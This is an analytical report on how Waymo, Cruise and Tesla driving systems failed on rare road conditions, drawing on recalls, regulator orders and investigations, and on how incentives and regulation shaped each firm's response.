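The engineers can alter a scene by changing how the car drives, by moving other road users and traffic lights, or by typing a description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene as the car's sensors would register it. Engineers can replay a real drive in which the car gave way to see whether it could safely have gone ahead. Simulation can therefore help Waymo remove needless caution as well as find dangers, so that robustness does less harm to ordinary performance.

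Waymo's announcement shows how realistic the simulated scenes look, but it gives no figures for how many faults they have exposed or how much they have improved the cars' driving. One scene shows furniture floating in standing floodwater on a suburban street. Two months later, a real Waymo car drove into a flood. A simulator that produces convincing pictures of water may still predict poorly whether the current can carry a car away. It also tests only the situations that engineers think to simulate, and Waymo's failures over the following months involved situations less unusual than encountering an elephant.

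Waymo's second precaution is to limit its cars' operating domain by keeping them off certain roads, either always or in certain weather. It sets these limits through the cars' maps and through weather rules that it can change within hours. It has widened the limits over time. Freeway trips in Los Angeles began in November 2025, and a year later Waymo offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

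When the software has low confidence about a situation, it can also send a request to Waymo's staff, who confirm what the car should do.

### When too many cars ask for help

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait for answers, which added to the congestion.

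A hypothetical example shows how fast such a backlog can grow. Ten staff who need 30 seconds for each request can answer 20 a minute. At a normal rate of five requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises the rate to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes for an answer. Fifteen staff could have kept up, but on a normal day they would be idle more than four-fifths of the time.

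In the earlier example of misread forms, the clerk cost $2 a form, however many forms arrived. A constant cost per form is a reasonable assumption when difficult inputs come up independently. But a power cut makes thousands of junctions difficult at once, so a firm that staffs its fallback for an average day may have too few people to cope. Waiting also does more harm in traffic than in an office, because a stationary car blocks other drivers and perhaps an ambulance. As the power cut went on and officials asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

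Within a week, Waymo announced that it would fix the problem by having the cars request help less often. It had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. The updated software alerts the cars to regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

This need not make the cars less safe, because a power cut makes it more likely that a signal that looks dark is really dead. When a car detects no light, either the signal is dead or the car has failed to see a working one. If each happens at one signal in 10,000 on a normal day, the chance that the signal is dead is about 50%, and a check is worth a short delay. During a power cut that has put out a third of the city's signals, the chance is 99.98%, and the check achieves almost nothing. A car with information about the power cut can skip the check that day and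 still make it on other days.

Waymo's account does not say how many cars stalled or for how long, so it is hard to judge how bad the failure was. Much of the harm fell on other road users, who could hardly have sued over a traffic jam. Waymo still acted quickly, probably because it needs the city's goodwill and blocking streets would damage it.

### A flood that the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas (TTNews), where the speed limit was 40 mph. The car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it. The flood swept the car away but injured nobody, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

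Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Manufacturers file these reports when they recall vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, publishes them. The report covers 3,791 cars. On faster roads, they might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

The car detected the water but responded badly, even though researchers regard detection as the hard part of a fallback. Slowing down is a sensible compromise at a large puddle, but it doesn't help much in a flood. The report gives no cause, but the software may have required a lot of evidence before stopping because a car stopped on a fast road could be hit from behind.

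Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its internal Safety Board decided on a recall. The cars already had the new limits and didn't have to go to a garage. Waymo also suspended its service in San Antonio for a time, according to TTNews. When it filed the report on May 6, it was still working on a permanent fix. The temporary limits reduced the fleet's coverage, and Waymo lost rides in heavy rain, when people may want a taxi most.

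### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo had recently begun driving on freeways, where its cars met inputs they handled badly. In six incidents on April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help the cars handle closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a ride that month in which a car carried a couple through a construction zone at dangerous speed while police chased it.

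Waymo said that in the May incidents its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Training on more pictures of traffic cones might help with the first problem but would do little for the second, in which a car may recognise the cones and cross them anyway to avoid the other hazard. Avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes are both sensible rules, but an engineer has to foresee that they can conflict before deciding which should take priority.

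Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars. Between June 16 and June 29, it gave the cars software that was better at recognising construction zones and ranked those zones above other freeway hazards. The cars would also slow down if they might already be in one, and remote staff could do more to help them. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, according to the federal filing, though *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* dates its return to late July. By either date, Waymo had gone more than five weeks with little or no freeway service.

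### School buses, before and after the fix

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's trouble with these buses began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

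The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the new release. In effect, the update produced a distribution shift inside the car, because it changed the inputs that one part of the software received from another, although nothing on the street had changed. A firm that improves its system every few weeks can therefore create failures on inputs that the system used to handle correctly, and tests on the original software would not reveal them.

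Waymo's monitoring found what turned out to be the first case on September 22, before the company had received any citations for the fault. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on October 30 Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. All 3,067 affected cars had it by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, but no collisions. Before deciding on a recall in December, its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

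On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the correction had been adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

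The correction may have made violations much less frequent despite these counts. The original fault was active for about two months before the correction reached the whole fleet, and almost a year passed between then and the inquiry, so even a much lower rate could produce more violations in the longer period. But the later violations show that Waymo had missed part of the problem, or that a different fault had the same effect. Engineers can check a correction against recorded incidents, but the next bus may stop at a different angle or on a wider road than the buses in those incidents.

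### Two recalls in November 2026

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. Both appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which takes the figures from the federal documents. One recall concerns junctions where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6, 13 days before it filed the recall.

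The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, the same kind of input as in June. Waymo cars drove into such lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6. According to the filing, as quoted by Wilkins, Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later (November 9, according to Rivers) three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 entries. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

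| Recall | Cars | First known incident | First limit on where cars drove | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | September 22, 2025 | None reported | November 5–17, 2025, but violations continued |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 | Same day | Still pending on May 6 |
| Construction zones | 3,871 | April 11, 2026 | April 20 or soon after | June 16–29, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
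| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | November 11 | Still pending on November 30 |
| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Not reported | None reported | Completed November 6 |

Waymo can narrow the operating domain within hours, while the software fixes took weeks and two of them did not fully work. But Waymo loses rides for as long as the limits last, so it has a strong reason to lift them once it believes a fix works. If the fault is rare, the company may believe this too early, because the fault may well not recur for a few weeks even if the fix is bad.

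The autumn incidents also suggest that Waymo's restraint has limits. In May, it restricted freeway driving one day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In October and early November, its cars entered closed lanes eight times over more than five weeks, and freeway rides apparently continued until California intervened.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, 2026, and the order became public six days later. The order bars the company from testing driverless cars or carrying passengers in them on any freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the two incidents that led to it. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding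 back traffic on Interstate 280. A widely shared video of the second incident shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The Burlingame incident cited by the DMV and the three entries that the recall filing dates to November 9 may be separate events or one event with conflicting dates.

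The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the agency stressed that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which had not fixed the problem.

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. The DMV has set no deadline for its decision. The order shifted the burden of proof to Waymo from the DMV, which previously had to find grounds for removing the cars.

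In April 2026, the DMV had adopted new rules to strengthen its oversight and enforcement, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The November order was narrower than the DMV's 2023 suspension of driverless permits held by Cruise, a rival. Waymo could continue on city streets, where it still gave more than half a million rides a week, but it lost part of its coverage, and some passengers now face longer trips.

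The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It probably had legal reasons as well, since a crash in a closed lane in Phoenix would be very hard to defend once California had called the same behaviour an imminent hazard.

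### How a good average can hide bad failures

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these recalls might suggest. By the company's analysis, its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones. The first figure covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

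Waymo's cars could have this record and still handle rare inputs poorly, because ordinary driving dominates the average. Over a distance where human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, 98 might happen in ordinary conditions and two in rare ones such as floods and lane closures. A robotaxi that avoided 90% of the ordinary crashes would have 9.8 of them. If it had four times as many crashes as people do in rare conditions, that would add eight, for a total of 17.8. It would have 82% fewer crashes than the human drivers overall, despite being much more dangerous than they are in rare conditions. The split is invented, and Waymo's cars may well do better than this in rare conditions, but the average alone isn't enough to establish that.

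A crash count also omits failures that happen not to cause a crash. None of the 11 entries into closed lanes in the autumn led to a collision. But even if one in five such entries normally did, there would be about a 9% chance of no collisions in 11 independent entries. Three cars entered on the same day, perhaps in the same place, so the evidence is weaker still. The record is therefore only mildly reassuring about the safety of people working in closed lanes.

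The analysis also combines data from many versions of the software. The school-bus fault arrived with a single update, and a fault that lasts two months may hardly affect an average over several years. The data end in June 2026, before any of the autumn incidents. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, since Waymo began offering freeway rides widely only in late 2025, so the overall figure is weak evidence about freeway driving. A firm also needs far more miles to support a claim about the rarest outcomes, such as deaths, than one about injuries.

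Still, the average matters when deciding whether to take the cars off the road. If Waymo's cars were as safe on freeways as they are overall, the restriction could cause more injuries, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. The DMV's decision makes sense if the agency thinks that freeway driving is much riskier than the average implies, or that Waymo can fix the fault fairly soon and will do it faster under pressure.

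### What riders and regulators respond to

Riders seem to respond mainly to their ordinary experience. At half a million rides a week, Waymo gave almost three million rides during the 40 days in which its cars entered closed lanes 11 times. That is about one entry per 260,000 rides, so someone who took ten typical rides a week would experience one about every 500 years on average. People who often use freeways would experience one sooner, but few customers will ever see the problem outside a video. The number of rides doesn't measure how many people avoid Waymo because of such videos, but it suggests that most customers have no strong reason to leave and that their choices put little pressure on Waymo to fix this fault.

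A regulator can see the whole fleet, where the same 11 entries amount to about two a week. The people most at risk are construction workers. Like the pedestrians Askell and colleagues describe, they are not Waymo's customers, but the DMV can act on their behalf. Both the DMV and NHTSA responded to a specific failure that continued after Waymo said it had dealt with it. Waymo's average record did not prevent either action, though it may help explain why the DMV took no action against the city service.

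Waymo's behaviour gives some support to both views of what makes firms pay for robustness. It built simulators and fallbacks in advance, as Critch would expect of a firm that can't sell a fragile product, and it restricted its own cars in April and May. But it corrected each of these faults only after cars had failed on public roads, and the autumn incidents ended only when a regulator barred its cars from freeways.

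While the California restriction lasts, Waymo can't collect evidence from driverless cars on freeways there, so it will have to make its case with other evidence, such as simulations and drives with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo presumably used much the same methods to test its June software, before the cars returned to the freeways and drove into closed lanes again.

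## Cruise: the collision that ended a robotaxi service

When California closed its freeways to Waymo in 2026, Waymo kept its city service. Its rival Cruise lost permission to run any driverless cars in the state in 2023, after a single collision. Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had run driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021. Its cars had covered more than five million miles before the collision, which injured a pedestrian.

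The collision is unusually well documented because Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent studied what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied what the company told regulators. Philip Koopman (2024), who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and was more critical of the car's design.

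### What the car did

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. The impact carried her onto the Nissan's bonnet and roof, then threw her in front of the Cruise car.

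| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 mph |
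| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 mph |

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, their predicted paths pointed to a possible collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path. After the Nissan hit her, the tracking became intermittent. The Cruise car finally braked because its sensors detected something in the road ahead that the software could not reliably identify.

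The collision software then had to determine which part of the car had struck her. It relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

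Her legs kept one wheel from turning normally, and the mismatch between the wheels triggered a different safety feature, which stopped the car. Without that feature, the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

### A fallback that relied on missing information

Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault that could have contributed to the collision. The fault was in the design, which had no adequate response to hitting a person and losing track of where she was. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle because it clears the road, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or right beside it. The sensors are least able to confirm this after a collision, the very event that triggers the pullover, because the car's own body hides a person who is that close.

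Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. Collisions are rare, so waiting after each one would disrupt traffic very little. If a fleet hit something 200 times a year and waited two minutes each time for a person to check the cameras, it would block lanes for about seven hours a year.

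Koopman suggests that Cruise's engineers may have designed the car to clear the road without waiting because the public had heavily criticised robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic. He doesn't show that this happened. If he is right, pressure to fix a common and visible failure made a rarer and much worse one more likely. Waymo took a similar risk after the San Francisco power cut, when it had its cars ask for help less often.

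### What an engineer could have foreseen

Cruise's staff called the demand that the car keep track of a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Probably nobody would have listed this exact chain of events as a test case, but an engineer can ask what the car should do after hitting a pedestrian, and realise that the pedestrian may end up underneath, without imagining a hit-and-run in the next lane. Koopman's rule is that the car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be under it. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

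It is harder to judge whether the car should have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent estimated that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than another second to brake, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. A computer can react faster. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact, which was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. A car programmed to brake whenever another vehicle hits someone in the next lane would therefore have had about two seconds to respond. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

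Koopman also criticises the car's earlier acceleration. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was walking through its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He thinks this may have broken California's traffic law, and it left less time to deal with a surprise.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard that the car had dragged the woman, according to Quinn Emanuel. The engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify grounding them, and Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case". But Cruise's cars had not injured a pedestrian before, so their five million miles of driving provided almost no evidence of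 how they would behave after injuring one.

Cruise met several government agencies that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The suspension order from California DMV (2023) states that the footage its officials saw ended when the car first stopped. They learned of the rest from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior staff knew this was untrue.

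Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and GM, found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators, and noted that Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA the same day. The firm did not interview any regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argues that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024).

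### From suspension to closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, but still let the company test cars with a safety driver. Within days, Cruise paused driverless service in its other cities. On November 2 it filed a recall of 950 vehicles, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision. Vogt resigned. According to Cruise, nine more people left in December, including leaders of the legal, government affairs and safety teams, and the chief product officer and head of communications also left. On December 14 the company announced that it would cut 24% of its staff.

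GM kept funding Cruise for a time after the collision. In June 2024 it gave Cruise another $850 million, enough to last into early 2025, and Cruise began driving again in Dallas and Houston with safety drivers, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi service and move Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for privately owned cars. GM's finance chief told investors that the company had already put $10 billion into the business, S&P Global reported. He expected the change to cut yearly spending of about $2 billion by more than half. GM also recorded a $0.5 billion charge for the decision (GM, 2025).

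### How much each failure cost

The DMV had two complaints, and either might have been enough for a suspension. The pullover suggested that Cruise's cars could not respond safely after an accident with a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose it, which made it harder for the agency to judge the cars' safety. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal provisions. Two concern danger from the cars, one concerns misrepresentation, and the agency applied the fourth to Cruise's silence about the dragging.

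Quinn Emanuel blames the suspension on the company's dealings with regulators and calls it a "self-inflicted wound". But the firm did not assess whether the cars were safe, so it had little basis for ruling out that the pullover alone would have led to a suspension. Koopman criticises the cars but still thinks poor disclosure was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted, which gives this view some support, though the agency may have needed the time to investigate.

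Other evidence suggests that the cars themselves were a reason for the suspension. The week before it, federal regulators had opened an investigation into how the cars behaved around pedestrians, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). The DMV also listed what Cruise had to provide before it would consider lifting the suspension. Quinn Emanuel describes eight items, of which five concern the cars or safety procedures and three concern the information Cruise had given regulators. Cruise might therefore still have been suspended, but for less time, if it had disclosed everything. It had a fix for the pullover by November 2, so the lost trust probably explains more of its long absence afterward than of the original order.

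Neither failure fully explains the closure. GM (2024) attributed it to the time and money needed to expand the service and to growing competition, and did not mention the collision. GM had an obvious motive to leave the collision out, but Cruise's finances make its explanation plausible. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, against revenue of less than $500 million. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023 alone, according to Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings*, and the collision came nine months into that year. GM's shares rose 2.7% on the day it announced the closure, so investors seem to have welcomed the end of the spending.

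The collision made Cruise's weak position worse by taking its driverless cars off the road while Waymo expanded. GM also cut its spending on Cruise afterwards, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*. At $2 billion a year, running Cruise for the 13 months between the suspension and the closure comes to about $2.2 billion. That is a better guide to the collision's cost than the $10 billion, most of which GM had already spent. Even $2.2 billion is probably too high, because GM kept the technology and some of the engineers.

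### Reputation as an incentive

Cruise's losses were far greater than its fine, which shows that losing a reputation can be expensive. But Cruise's reputation with regulators mattered most. The DMV stopped the service before anyone could learn whether passengers would have stayed away.

Given the size of the loss, Cruise's earlier choice looks like a mistake even for a firm that cared only about profit. If Cruise had assumed a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $2 billion, the expected loss would have been $20 million a year. Having cars wait for remote staff after a collision would surely have cost less. Cruise had either not thought of the risk or rated it far too low. With this kind of overconfidence, which Askell and colleagues warn about, even a firm that cares about its reputation won't act to prevent a failure, because it doesn't expect one.

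Concern for reputation also made Cruise's conduct worse after the collision. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Executives became so intent on correcting this that they held back the facts about the dragging, partly to avoid more bad press. If other firms conclude that Cruise suffered mainly for its silence, they may learn to disclose failures promptly. Prompt disclosure would help regulators demand repairs, but it would not by itself lead firms to look for such failures before they happen.

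### Whether rivals changed

No published figures show that a rival spent more or tested differently because of Cruise. The best evidence, from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, is mixed. On May 8, 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit an empty Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again, Carrier Management (2025) reported. The rider had minor injuries. The recall report (NHTSA, 2025) covers 270 vehicles that might, in rare cases, start moving without continuing to detect a person lying next to them.

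Zoox's faulty software had been on the road since August 2024, nine months after Cruise's public recall notice described a car that moved off after hitting a person low on the ground. The two faults differ in detail, but in both, the car moves after losing track of someone lying close to it. Cruise's example evidently had not led Zoox to find and remove the danger in advance.

Zoox behaved very differently after its collision. It paused all its driverless cars and told outlets including heise online (*Amazon subsidiary Zoox*) that it had shared information and video with the authorities. All its cars on public roads had new software by May 21, 13 days after the collision. Zoox may have learned this from Cruise, though a careful company might have done the same anyway, and disclosure is easier when the injuries are minor. Zoox has continued to find some gaps only once its cars are on the road.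 After one of them struggled in heavy smoke near a fire, Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis and added smoke detection, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

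## Tesla: driver assistance on cameras alone, and the jury's verdict

Waymo and Cruise had to build fallbacks for cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells driver-assistance software to private owners. Its older product, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets. With both products, the person at the wheel remains responsible and must watch the road and take over when the software fails, so Tesla can sell software that would be far too unreliable for a robotaxi.

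Relying on the driver as a fallback costs Tesla very little, but drivers may catch a smaller share of mistakes as the software improves. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99% of them, so that one gets through every 100,000 miles. If the software improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles, but drivers relax and catch only 90%, one still gets through every 100,000 miles.

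### What radar and lidar add

Low sun can swamp a camera's picture, while fog and dust scatter light and hide objects behind a haze. Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes. The waves are much longer than a fog droplet or a dust grain is wide, so most pass through, and the echoes also show how fast an object is approaching. But ordinary car radar gives a coarse picture, in which a stopped car can be hard to tell from a road sign or a bridge. Lidar, which Waymo uses, gives a much finer picture. It supplies its own laser light, so it works in the dark and usually copes with glare better than a camera, but thick fog and dust scatter its light too.

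Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised radar when Tesla's cars still had it. Around 2015, he said that it could see through "fog, rain, snow, and dust". In September 2016, he said that it would register a dense object that the cameras didn't recognise, even an alien spaceship. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, quotes these remarks. Radar can therefore help with many kinds of unusual input, because a car with radar doesn't need to have learned what an object is to avoid hitting it.

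Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla argues that good cameras and software should be enough, because people drive by sight and road signs, lane markings and brake lights are made to be seen. But people also crash in fog and low sun, so matching human drivers in those conditions is a modest standard.

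Musk also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar reports an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the software has to choose between them. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, by the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026), reports that Tesla built its own high-precision radar, fitted it to some cars, and then dropped it because it made the combined signal noisier. AI wrote that article from public information, so it is weak evidence for the details.

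The problem Musk describes is real. Suppose cameras miss 1% of hazards on a clear day and 50% in fog, while radar misses 10% in both. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a hazard, and the two fail independently, it misses 0.1% on clear days and 5% in fog. But if every 10,000 miles the cameras cause one needless stop and the radar causes four, the car makes about five. Most driving happens in clear weather, so owners would notice the needless stops far more than the extra safety.

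Needless braking may be less dangerous than it feels. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This weakens the case for tolerating missed hazards to avoid false alarms, although a car that combined radar and cameras badly might brake needlessly more often than those Teslas did.

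Musk's view seems to have depended on which radar Tesla could buy. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays earlier reporting, describes a private message in which he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but he thought no satisfactory radar of that kind existed. According to the same report, he overruled Tesla engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

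Using only cameras also saves money, because Tesla has fewer parts to buy, wire and calibrate, and its engineers train on only one kind of data. The saving on parts has since shrunk. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar costs roughly 1,000 yuan (about $140) in China, and that even cars priced around 100,000 yuan now have it.

Tesla's strongest advantage is its fleet, which can record many events that Waymo has to simulate. In October 2024, Tesla wrote that its cars together cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so that FSD could react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. At that rate, they cover about 206 million miles a day, and an event that happens once in a billion miles comes up about every five days.

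However, recordings help only if the cameras captured the hazard. Thousands of videos of thick fog can teach software to recognise fog, but not to detect a car that the fog hides completely. Engineers also have to find the rare events among the recordings. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and the agency believes some crashes may be missing from Tesla's reports as a result.

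### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that about 2.4 million cars had FSD.

When Tesla began removing radar, it introduced a detector meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor. Tesla replaced a sensor that works in fog with a fallback that depends on a timely warning and an attentive driver. By March 2026, NHTSA had linked nine crashes to poor visibility. In the crashes it reviewed, the detector missed common visibility problems or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

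Tesla started work on a better detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself, on November 28, 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the new detector might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. As of March, NHTSA didn't know which cars had it. Tesla has also announced "direct photon-counting", a method of processing raw camera data that it says eliminates the effect of glare.

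On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, covering about 3.2 million cars and six more possible incidents. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's letter of July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), demanded everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks bears on what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The document's contents aren't public, and its title alone is weak evidence.

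The letter also covers Tesla's decision in 2024 to change its poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and remove the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a driver who is looking away needs the warning most and can easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA requested any tests Tesla had done of the change's effect on safety, and asked what Tesla had given up when it reduced false alarms in poor visibility. It set a deadline of August 12, with fines of up to $139 million for failing to answer. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

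The nine known crashes amount to one for every 356,000 cars, so almost no owner will learn of the problem from experience. NHTSA calls glare, fog and dust relatively common, so a driver who often goes through them without trouble may well conclude that FSD can handle them.

### A crash outside the operating domain

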